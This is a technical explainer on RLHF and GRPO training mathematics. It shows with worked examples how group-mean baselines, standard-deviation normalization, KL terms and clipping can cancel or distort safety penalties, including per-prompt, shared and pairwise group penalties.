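# Safety penalties that produce no gradient: how baselines, normalization, KL terms and clipping erase or distort them in RLHF-style training

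## How a penalty in the reward becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimizer changes the model's weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely. In classic RLHF, the rewards come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In many newer training runs, they come from a program that checks an answer or executes code. The weight update has much the same form in both cases.

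Developers who want to discourage unsafe behaviour often subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r = R - \lambda C$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $C$ is the cost of the response (say, 1 if a safety classifier flags it and 0 if not), and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. How strongly training discourages the behaviour depends on more than $\lambda$, because the optimizer never uses $r$ directly. The training code subtracts a reference value from the reward, often divides by a measure of spread, may penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and limits how far one batch can move it. After these steps, some penalties keep the weight the developer chose, others become stronger or weaker, and some cancel exactly and have no effect on training.

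### From reward to update

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and researchers call the whole distribution the policy. The reward comes from outside the model, so there is usually no derivative of the reward with respect to the weights to follow. Policy-gradient methods get around this by sampling responses and differentiating their log-probabilities instead. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the whole family to one shape:

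$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is a single number that sets the sign and size of the step. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing. A penalty inside the reward can therefore change the update only by changing $A$.

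The simplest choice is $A = r$, and it is a noisy one. If all the responses to a prompt score between 9 and 10, every one of them gets a strong push upward, the worst nearly as strong as the best, and the model improves only because the better ones get slightly more over many samples. The usual remedy is a baseline $b$, a reference value that the code subtracts from the reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built one into the REINFORCE algorithm:

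$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, (r - b) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The baseline must not depend on the response just sampled; under that condition, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Williams's theorem gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, and the algorithms now in use differ largely in which one they pick.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take theirs from a critic, a network that learns to predict the reward still to come. In the simplest form of their method (PPO), without discounting, the advantage at token $t$ of a response that ends at token $T$ is

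$$A_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the prompt and the tokens so far. Most implementations also blend in the critic's predictions at later tokens to cut noise.

For a language model, the critic is typically another network of about the same size, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

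$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ has the same $A_i$. The original experiments used groups of 64 responses. The paper's name for the multiplier, "gradient coefficient", is in some ways clearer than "advantage", because the coefficient is 1 for every example in ordinary supervised fine-tuning but can vary in size and sign in GRPO.

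Some methods subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, including Dr. GRPO, a variant Lambert describes. The default method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does the same and then multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. A group mean technically breaks Williams's condition, because it includes the reward of the response being scored. This has little effect, since Lambert shows that the result equals the leave-one-out version up to a constant factor. In that version, each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. With four responses, using the group mean shrinks every advantage to three quarters of its leave-one-out value.

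The standard deviation can also be computed in two ways, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The population version divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$ before taking the square root, and the sample version divides it by $G-1$. Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives the GRPO formula with $G$, but the accompanying code calls a PyTorch function that uses $G-1$ by default. All worked examples here use the population version, which makes every advantage in a group of four about 15% larger than the sample version would. The choice of version never changes the sign of an advantage.

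### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the model samples $G = 4$ responses to one prompt. The first two solve the task and the last two fail, so $R = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. The first response also breaks a safety rule, so $C = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the developer has set $\lambda = 0.5$. For now, let the advantage be the reward minus the group mean, with no division. The penalty changes the rewards to $(0.5, 1, 0, 0)$, which lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.375.

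| Response | R | C | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty | Penalty's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (solves, violates) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 2 (solves, clean) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| 3 (fails, clean) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| 4 (fails, clean) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

The last column shows the penalty's entire effect on this update. For mean-centred advantages, it always equals $-\lambda(C_i - \bar{C})$, where $\bar{C}$ is the group's average cost.

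The violation lowers the group mean, so the advantages of the three responses that broke no rule each rise by 0.125, although their own rewards have not changed. As a result, the safety penalty makes training discourage two wrong answers less than before. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same side effect in a trainer that adjusted rewards to shorten reasoning.

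The first row matters more because the violating response still has a positive advantage, so its own term in the update still makes it more likely. A toy model shows the size of the effect. It can give only these four responses, each with probability 25% and its own adjustable score (a logit), and one training step adds each response's advantage to its score. Without the penalty, the violating response goes from 25% to about 37%. With the penalty, it still rises, but only to about 26%. Its advantage in this group is $0.5 - 0.75\lambda$, which turns negative only when $\lambda$ exceeds two thirds.

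The effect of $\lambda = 0.5$ can change during training, though. Suppose clean solutions become more common, and a later group contains the violating solution, two clean solutions and one failure. The rewards are now $(0.5, 1, 1, 0)$ and the mean is 0.625, so the violating response has an advantage of −0.125. Training now discourages the same response it previously encouraged, with the same penalty, only because the other responses in the group got better.

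### A lower reward and the same update

If the penalty instead applies to all four responses, $C = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. The rewards fall to $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ and their mean falls from 0.5 to 0. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, the same as with no penalty, so the penalty contributes zero to every response's advantage.

A line of algebra shows why. Write $g_i$ for the log-probability gradient of response $i$ and $\bar{r}$ for the group's mean reward. The group's average update direction is

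$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_i \sum_j (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

On the right-hand side, the reward appears only as a difference between two responses, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore it, because a uniform shift doesn't change the standard deviation either. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, an estimate that averages one function over all small subsets of a sample, such as all pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains less technically that a completion is reinforced for being better than the other completions for the same prompt, and that a high absolute reward is not enough.

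Developers reading a training log tend to watch the mean reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a trainer in the open-source library TRL, lists it among the logged metrics, along with a separate mean for each reward function. In the example, penalizing one response lowered the mean by 0.125 and changed all four advantages. Penalizing every response lowered it by 0.5 but changed none of them. So a drop in mean reward when a developer switches on a penalty shows only that the code is subtracting something, not that the penalty is training the model. A later recovery is also weak evidence, because the task reward alone can shift the model toward responses that happen to incur smaller penalties.

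A term that barely changes the reward can also dominate the update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents trained with GRPO and a small extra reward for accurate predictions, which enters the update through the same calculation as a safety penalty would. The extra reward could change an episode's return by no more than its weight. But in groups where every attempt at the task had failed, little else varied, so after normalization this small term could make up most of the advantage. Once the predictions stopped varying within the group, the term no longer contributed to the advantage.

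### Where the code can alter a penalty

The PPO loop in Lambert's lecture and the GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* share most of their order of execution. Put together, they give a penalty these places to change or disappear:

1. The reward function computes the cost. A cap or a threshold at this point can give two responses the same charge even though one is far worse.
2. The trainer combines the reward terms. Hugging Face's trainer calls each reward function and, as standard, adds up the results, with weights if the developer supplies them, before it normalizes the total. Normalizing each term before adding gives a different balance between task and safety.
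3. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from each token's reward. This is a charge, with coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL charge and the safety term then go into the same advantage.
4. The baseline comes off, whether it is a group mean or a critic's prediction.
5. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the weight of the penalty in the advantage is no longer the $\lambda$ that the developer set.
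6. Many PPO implementations normalize the advantages once more, over the whole batch. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removes this step, on the grounds that advantages ought to shrink as the policy approaches its optimum and normalization blows them up again.
7. The loss multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio, commonly at 20% either side of 1. Once a token has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage pushes it, its gradient is zero, penalty included. With a single update per batch the ratio stays at 1 and the clip never acts. That was the setting in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and it is Hugging Face's default.
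8. GRPO adds its KL penalty here, in the loss, where it cannot mix with the advantage. Hugging Face's trainer sets its coefficient to zero unless the developer asks for it.

Subtracting a group mean at step 4 removes any reward that all responses to a prompt share, and the later steps only rescale or clip what remains. If the penalty's contribution is zero after the subtraction, no later step can restore it. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because a larger shared penalty also cancels completely.

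### Four kinds of penalty

What happens to a penalty therefore depends above all on how it varies among the responses to a single prompt. Four kinds behave differently enough to need separate treatment:

- A constant penalty takes the same amount from every response to every prompt.
- A per-prompt penalty depends on the prompt alone. A classifier might rate the user's request as risky, for example, and the code might subtract that rating from the reward of every response to it.
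- A group-shared penalty depends on the whole group of responses, and every member pays the same amount.
- A clipped penalty rises with the cost of the individual response, but only up to a limit. With a cap of 1, responses with costs of 3 and 9 both pay for 1, and in a group where every response exceeds the cap the charge is as flat as a constant one.

Group-shared penalties are especially easy to mistake for working ones because they vary with the model's behavior. In the running example, one response in four breaks the rule. Subtracting 0.5 from that response's reward brings the group's mean reward to 0.375. Suppose the developer instead subtracts $\lambda$ times the group's violation rate, or $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, from every response's reward. The mean is again 0.375, so on this batch both runs would log the same mean reward and violation rate, but only the penalty applied to the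 violating response alone would change the update.

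## Constant and per-prompt penalties

If a developer subtracts 1 from the reward of every response to a prompt labelled dangerous, or subtracts the prompt's risk rating (say, 0.7 for a question about picking locks), a refusal and a full set of instructions lose the same amount. The penalty therefore adds nothing to the gradient on average.

### The score-function identity

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, it follows that

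$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the score, which gives the identity its name. Now let $c(x)$ be any charge that depends on the prompt alone. It has the same value for every $y$, so it comes out of the sum:

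$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\lambda\, c(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\lambda\, c(x) \cdot 0 = 0$$

Lambert uses the same identity to justify baselines, and a per-prompt penalty is mathematically another baseline. The model can't lower the average penalty because it has no influence over which prompts it receives. Adding a KL penalty doesn't give the per-prompt penalty any effect either, because the best policy still depends on reward only through differences between responses to the same prompt.

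A policy with two outcomes shows the cancellation in numbers. Let the model violate a rule with probability $p$, controlled by a single logit $\theta$, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The log-probability gradient is $1-p$ for a violation and $-p$ for a clean response. With $p = 0.2$ and a charge of 1:

| Sampled response | Probability | Log-probability gradient | Contribution of a flat charge | Contribution of a charge on violations only |
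|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Clean | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |

The constant penalty discourages violations as strongly as a penalty applied only to violations. But it also discourages clean responses, which raises the probability of a violation. Clean responses are four times as common and each has a quarter of the effect, so the two effects cancel, as they would at any other value of $p$.

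The developer can make the lock-picking penalty affect training by multiplying the prompt's risk rating by a measure of how much the response complies. If the rating is 0.7 and two of four responses comply while two refuse, the penalties become $(0.7, 0.7, 0, 0)$, and the rating determines how strongly training discourages compliance.

The problem is less obvious when a safety classifier reads the prompt and the response together but reacts mostly to the prompt. Four responses to the same prompt might receive penalties of 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80. The average of 0.80 looks substantial, but it applies equally to all four responses, so only the differences of 0.01 can train the model.

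### Exact cancellation and cancellation on average

A group-mean baseline removes a per-prompt penalty exactly in every batch, as in the earlier four-response example, even if the penalty differs between prompts. If the trainer instead subtracts one mean for the whole batch, two equally common prompts with penalties of 0 and 5 keep offsets of +2.5 and −2.5. These offsets cancel only on average, and they also increase the batch's standard deviation, which matters if the trainer divides by it.

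Without a baseline, the full constant penalty stays in each update as noise. In the two-outcome example, a constant penalty of size $c$ adds noise with a standard deviation of $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or $0.4c$, per response. A constant penalty of 10 adds noise of 4.0, while a working penalty of weight 1 gives an average push of 0.16. The trainer would have to average 625 responses to bring the noise down to the size of that push. A small constant penalty can reduce noise instead. If task rewards average about 1, subtracting 1 from all of them has about the same effect as a sensible baseline.

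Two experiments on reasoning problems, neither involving a safety penalty, show how much the averaging matters when every reward shifts by a constant. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0 or 1, using rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Only correct answers contribute to the update when the baseline is 0, and only wrong answers contribute when it is 1. Raising the baseline from 0 to 1 is the same as subtracting 1 from every reward. Each update averaged 512 responses, and on science questions both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO.

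Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, trained small Llama and Qwen models on a single problem, with one sampled response per update and no baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, the models learned to solve the problem almost every time, typically within a few hundred updates. With rewards of −1 and 0, they failed to learn it, and their accuracy on test problems kept falling. Both reward scales give the same average gradient at any given setting of the weights, so the failure must come from the individual updates. The likely reason is that a correct answer with reward 0 produces no gradient, while an update on a wrong answer lowers that answer's probability and raises that of all other answers, including wrong ones. Subtracting a group mean would have given both reward scales the same advantages.

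### What an uncancelled charge does to a training run

Hu and colleagues' result fits an older finding that the choice of baseline affects more than gradient noise. Researchers had long assumed that it affected only noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by computing the baseline that minimizes gradient variance, then shifting it up or down by the same amount. The two shifted baselines give gradients with equal variance, so they should perform equally well if only noise matters.

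The choice of baseline can change which action a policy settles on. On a toy problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher of two baselines ended at the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled permanently on the second best. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training reinforces whatever the model happens to sample and makes the model more likely to sample it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which keeps the model trying alternatives for longer. They also proved that there is a three-action problem where the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on a worse action, while a baseline with higher variance leads it to the best one with certainty. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), concluded that the main benefit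 of a value baseline in this setting is to make updates less aggressive, rather than to reduce their variance.

A constant penalty of $c$ that nothing cancels turns the reward $R$ into $R - c$, just as a baseline of $c$ would. It can change how a run unfolds, and even where it ends, despite having an average gradient of zero. It can't steer training toward safe responses in particular, because it applies equally to all responses. If the trainer subtracts a group mean, the penalty cancels and has none of these effects. The evidence comes from small toy problems and a gridworld, mostly with natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps for rarely chosen actions. How strong the effect is in a large language model remains an open question.

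The identity also assumes that the current model generated the responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that some mismatch between the sampling model and the model being trained is inevitable in practical systems. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) works out what a constant does when nothing corrects for that mismatch. A positive baseline, which is equivalent to a constant penalty, pushes the policy away from the distribution that produced the samples, while a constant bonus pulls the policy back toward it.

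In the two-outcome example, suppose the samples come from a model with a 20% violation rate and the current model's rate is 10%. A constant penalty of 1 on every sample then contributes an average of −0.1 to the logit, which lowers the rate further. If the current model's rate is instead 30%, the same penalty contributes +0.1 and raises the rate further. In both cases, the penalty pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. The probability ratio in the PPO and GRPO losses corrects for this until clipping removes part of the correction.

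In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer sum to 1, so raising the first and lowering the second have the same average gradient. Yet with many attempts per problem, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on correct answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while the version trained on wrong answers did not. Old samples may help explain the difference, and clipping is another possible cause. The trainer split each batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so later updates used slightly old samples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* made one update per batch and found no such gap, though it measured accuracy on single attempts and used different problems.

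Subtracting the group mean exactly cancels a penalty that is the same for every response in the group, however old the samples are. A constant added to the advantages after that subtraction does not cancel. AsymRE, a method from Meta, deliberately adds such a constant by setting the baseline slightly below the group mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that the resulting extra term trains the model to imitate the responses of an older version of itself. A developer who subtracts a flat penalty from the advantages instead of the rewards therefore changes the update, but not in a way that favours safe responses.

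### Reward models cannot learn the offset

In classic RLHF, a per-prompt penalty can't even get into the reward model. Developers usually train that model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

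Now add any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to both rewards. The difference becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and the predicted preference stays the same. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% preference for the first response, and so do rewards of −8 and −9. The training loss is also the same in both cases, so no amount of comparison data can tell the reward model which pair is right. An annotator who finds a request appalling can still only report which of the two answers is better.

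*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes the free additive constant in the scores by requiring them to sum to zero. One such constraint is enough when comparisons connect all the items in a single pool. A reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has a separate free constant for every prompt. The trained network still outputs some reward level for each prompt, but that level comes from its initialization and from side effects of learning the differences. It is therefore risky to treat a low average reward on a prompt as a sign that the prompt is dangerous, or to apply one safety threshold to raw rewards across prompts.

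### When a constant depends on the response after all

A penalty cancels only if every response to a prompt loses the same total amount, so a constant per-token penalty does not cancel when responses differ in length. Suppose the code subtracts 0.01 for every token on dangerous prompts, and four responses have lengths of 100, 100, 300 and 300 tokens. Their penalties are 1, 1, 3 and 3. After the mean is subtracted, the penalty raises the advantage of each short response by 1 and lowers that of each long one by 1. If the short responses are harmful recipes and the long ones are careful refusals, the safety penalty trains the model toward the recipes.

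A constant penalty per step has a similar effect on agents, since an agent can avoid later penalties by stopping early. Suppose an agent completes a ten-step task 60% of the time, for a reward of 1. Without a penalty, attempting the whole task earns 0.6 on average and giving up earns nothing. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, working through all ten steps earns $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$ on average, while quitting after two earns $-0.2$. Training then favours quitting, even though the penalty is the same at every step. The developer might welcome this on a dangerous task, but the penalty would discourage a safe way of finishing just as much.

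In multi-turn tasks, a penalty that depends only on the current situation can still train the actions that led there. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to open a file of passwords, then writes a reply, and the code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the file is open at the second turn. This is a per-prompt penalty for the reply, so its average gradient there is zero, but it still trains the agent not to open the file. If the agent opens the file 40% of the time, the average gradient on the logit for opening it is $-0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = -0.12$. *Stable Asynchrony* gives the general rule for single tokens, which is that a baseline may depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, but not on the token it applies to.

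Whether this penalty affects the choice to open the file depends on how the trainer forms its groups. If it samples whole conversations from the first turn, the model opens the file in some and not in others, so the penalty varies within the group. If it splits conversations up and treats each history as a fixed prompt for the next reply, all responses in a group start with the file in the same state, open or closed, so the penalty cancels and is never applied to the choice to open the file.

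### Potential-based shaping

Some reward terms vary from step to step and yet leave the best policy unchanged by design. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were looking for a safe way to give a learner intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. They cite a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving toward a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because moving away again cost nothing. Their remedy is to give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to reward only changes in that number:

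$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which language-model training usually sets to 1. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. A language model's starting state is its prompt, so the shaping rewards and penalties add up to a constant for each prompt. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping terms preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and that any other shaping term makes the learner prefer a worse policy in some environment.

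A safety term in this form would set the potential to minus the current danger. Suppose the agent from the previous example starts at danger 0, opens the password file and moves to danger 1, stays there for a step, and then finishes. The shaping rewards are −1, 0 and +1. The agent loses 1 for opening the file and gets it back at the end, so if the most rewarding policy included opening the file before the term was added, it still does.

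In PPO, the early charge can still help the critic link a later penalty to the action that caused it, so shaping may speed up learning when the reward already contains a real safety term. Basic GRPO, which uses one total reward per response, doesn't get this benefit because the shaping total is the same for every response in the group. To discourage ending in a dangerous state, the developer has to leave out the final refund. An agent that finishes with the file open is then left with the charge of 1, and the term becomes an ordinary penalty on the outcome.

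## Penalties computed from the whole group

Some safety goals concern several responses at once. If a model leaks a password in one conversation out of a hundred, an attacker can get it by asking repeatedly. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of risk in agents carrying out ordinary requests. On one benchmark, 10% of runs contained a hidden hazard, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter agent caused harm in 31% of those, or about 3% of all runs. The chance of harm in at least one of 16 runs of the same request was 38%.

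A developer might copy this metric into the reward by penalizing every response in a group if any one of them leaks. Another might penalize responses for resembling one another, for example when training a model to write varied attacks for safety tests. Dong and colleagues did neither, since their training reward scores each run separately, but researchers often use rewards computed from the whole group to make models' answers more diverse. With a group-mean baseline, the shared leak penalty has no effect on training, and the similarity penalty loses more than half its weight.

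### Why the usual argument fails

Suppose the first of four responses leaks a secret, so $C = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the code subtracts 1 from the reward of all four responses. Ignoring the task reward, the first response's reward and its leave-one-out baseline are both −1, so its advantage is zero. If it hadn't leaked the secret, both would be 0 and its advantage would still be zero, because the penalty changes the reward and the baseline by the same amount.

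Under Williams's condition, a baseline must not depend on the response being scored. A baseline computed from the other responses' rewards meets this condition under an ordinary penalty, because the model samples each response independently. A penalty computed from the whole group breaks it, because one response can change the penalties on the others.

GAPO, the method introduced in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2025), lowers a response's reward when its answer is common within the group. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues argued that standard theory still covers rewards that depend on the whole group, because the gradient estimate stays unbiased as long as the reward formula doesn't contain the model's weights. That is true if the trainer multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by the group's total reward. But GAPO, like GRPO,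 multiplies it by the response's own reward minus the group mean, which gives a different average update.

### Own value and externality

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what that update is. They take the goal to be a high average reward across the group, and they assume only that the reward formula treats a response's groupmates interchangeably. Two quantities then describe a response $y$:

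$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{G} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y]$$

The own value of $y$ is its expected reward. The externality is the expected total reward of the other $G-1$ responses when $y$ is in their group. For an ordinary penalty, the externality is the same for every $y$, so it drops out.

The true gradient of the group's average reward has to count both, because making $y$ more likely changes what $y$ earns and what its groupmates earn. A leave-one-out baseline instead gives the advantage

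$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j$$

Averaged over everything except $y_k$, this equals $\text{own}(y_k) - \text{ext}(y_k)/(G-1)$. Both updates therefore have the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\, \text{ext}(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for the true gradient and $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$ for the leave-one-out baseline. Subtracting the group mean gives the same $\alpha$, since it only rescales the leave-one-out advantage. With a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, such as a constant, $\alpha$ is 0.

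So GRPO counts the externality with the wrong sign. In a group of four, $\alpha$ is −1/3, so a response gets credit for lowering the rewards of the other three. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament, in which each player's payoff is its own reward minus the average of its rivals' rewards. Larger groups bring $\alpha$ closer to 0 but never make it positive.

The group's average reward may not always be the right goal. A developer might want to judge each response on its own reward, with the other responses held fixed, which would correspond to $\alpha = 0$. But it is hard to think of a safety goal that calls for a negative $\alpha$.

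### Shared, pairwise and competitive penalties

The identity gives the weight of a group term in the average update, relative to an ordinary reward with weight 1:

| Group term | Weight in the true gradient | Weight with a group-mean baseline | At G = 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all responses | $G$ | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Symmetric pairwise | 2 | $(G-2)/(G-1)$ | 0, 2/3, 6/7 |
| Win rate within the group | 0 | $G/(G-1)$ | 2, 4/3, 8/7 |

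If all responses receive the same group reward, the externality is $G-1$ times the own value, and multiplying it by $-1/(G-1)$ cancels the own value. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran into this in *Sample What You Say* while training a model to sample from a stated probability distribution. They scored each group by how closely its answers matched the distribution and gave that score to every response. In a ten-step pilot run, the logged gradient norm was zero at every step. A developer who added the same safety penalty to every response's task reward wouldn't see the problem in the gradient norm, because the task reward would keep it above zero.

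For a similarity penalty, suppose each response pays its average similarity to the others. The similarity between two responses enters the group's total twice, once in each one's penalty, so the own value and the externality vary by the same amount. The true gradient counts that amount with weight $1 + 1 = 2$ and GRPO with weight $1 - 1/(G-1)$. The fraction that survives is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

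which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and stays below one half however large the group. With two responses, both pay for the same similarity, so the penalty cancels in every batch. Moving from groups of four to groups of eight raises the effective weight by 29%, even if the developer leaves $\lambda$ alone. Terms that compare responses three at a time keep less than a third of their weight.

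Penalties based on win rates, by contrast, can train the model even though their true gradient is zero. Suppose a judge compares every pair of responses for safety, and each response's penalty is the share of its comparisons that it loses. These shares always average one half, so training cannot lower the average penalty. The group-mean baseline nevertheless trains the model toward responses that win their comparisons, with slightly more than full weight. Most developers would want that, and Gao and colleagues call the amplification harmless on its own. But the logged average penalty stays at one half even while the model becomes safer.

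### When a larger penalty weight helps

For a symmetric pairwise penalty in groups of three or more, the developer can restore the right balance by multiplying $\lambda$ by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$, which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two because the penalty has zero weight there, just as a penalty shared equally by every member does in a group of any size.

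Penalties that weight similarity by something about the individual response are harder to repair. DARLING, the method introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), multiplies a response's quality by its distance from the rest of the group. With quality $q$, distance $d_{12}$ and reward $q(1 + \lambda d_{12})$, the first response in a group of two has the advantage

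$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d_{12})$$

Two good answers get zero whether they are different or identical. A larger $\lambda$ only widens the gap between the better and the worse response, most of all in the pairs that differ most. A safety penalty equal to a response's severity times its similarity to the others has the same structure.

In larger groups, no single coefficient makes GRPO follow the true gradient of such a reward, although some come close. Gao and colleagues computed the outcome exactly for small sets of possible answers, with graded quality and continuous distances. With the best coefficient they tried, GRPO reached 11% of the corrected method's objective value in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight.

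### Crediting each response with the difference it makes

The corrected method, Team-GRPO, recomputes the group's reward as if one response had never been sampled. Write $S$ for the total reward of the group and $S_{-k}$ for the total that the other responses would have received without response $k$. The advantage is

$$A_k = S - \frac{G}{G-1}\, S_{-k}$$

The first term includes response $k$'s effect on every reward in the group. The second doesn't depend on response $k$, so it is a valid baseline.

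In the leak example, $S = -4$. Without the leaking response, no response receives a penalty, so $S_{-1} = 0$ and the leaking response's advantage is −4. Without one of the clean responses, the remaining three still receive a penalty of 1 each, so that clean response's advantage is $-4 + \tfrac{4}{3} \times 3 = 0$.

| Response | Charge | Advantage after ordinary centring | Total if this response is removed | Team-GRPO advantage |
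|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leaks) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 (clean) | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 (clean) | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 (clean) | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

If two responses leak, removing either one still leaves the other, so all four advantages are zero again. This is correct for a penalty that depends only on whether anyone leaked, but it means that a model that leaks often rarely gets a gradient from the penalty. If the model leaks with probability $p$, a group of four contains exactly one leak with probability $4p(1-p)^3$. That is 41% of groups when $p = 0.2$ but only 0.4% when $p = 0.9$.

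Penalizing only the responses that leak avoids this problem and also lowers the chance that a group contains a leak. At $p = 0.9$, this individual penalty pushes on the leak logit about 250 times as strongly, on average, as the corrected shared penalty. At $p = 0.01$, the shared penalty pushes nearly four times as strongly as the individual one, but a larger $\lambda$ on the individual penalty would make up for that. A group penalty is worth using mainly when no single response is at fault, for example if four responses each reveal a different quarter of an encryption key.

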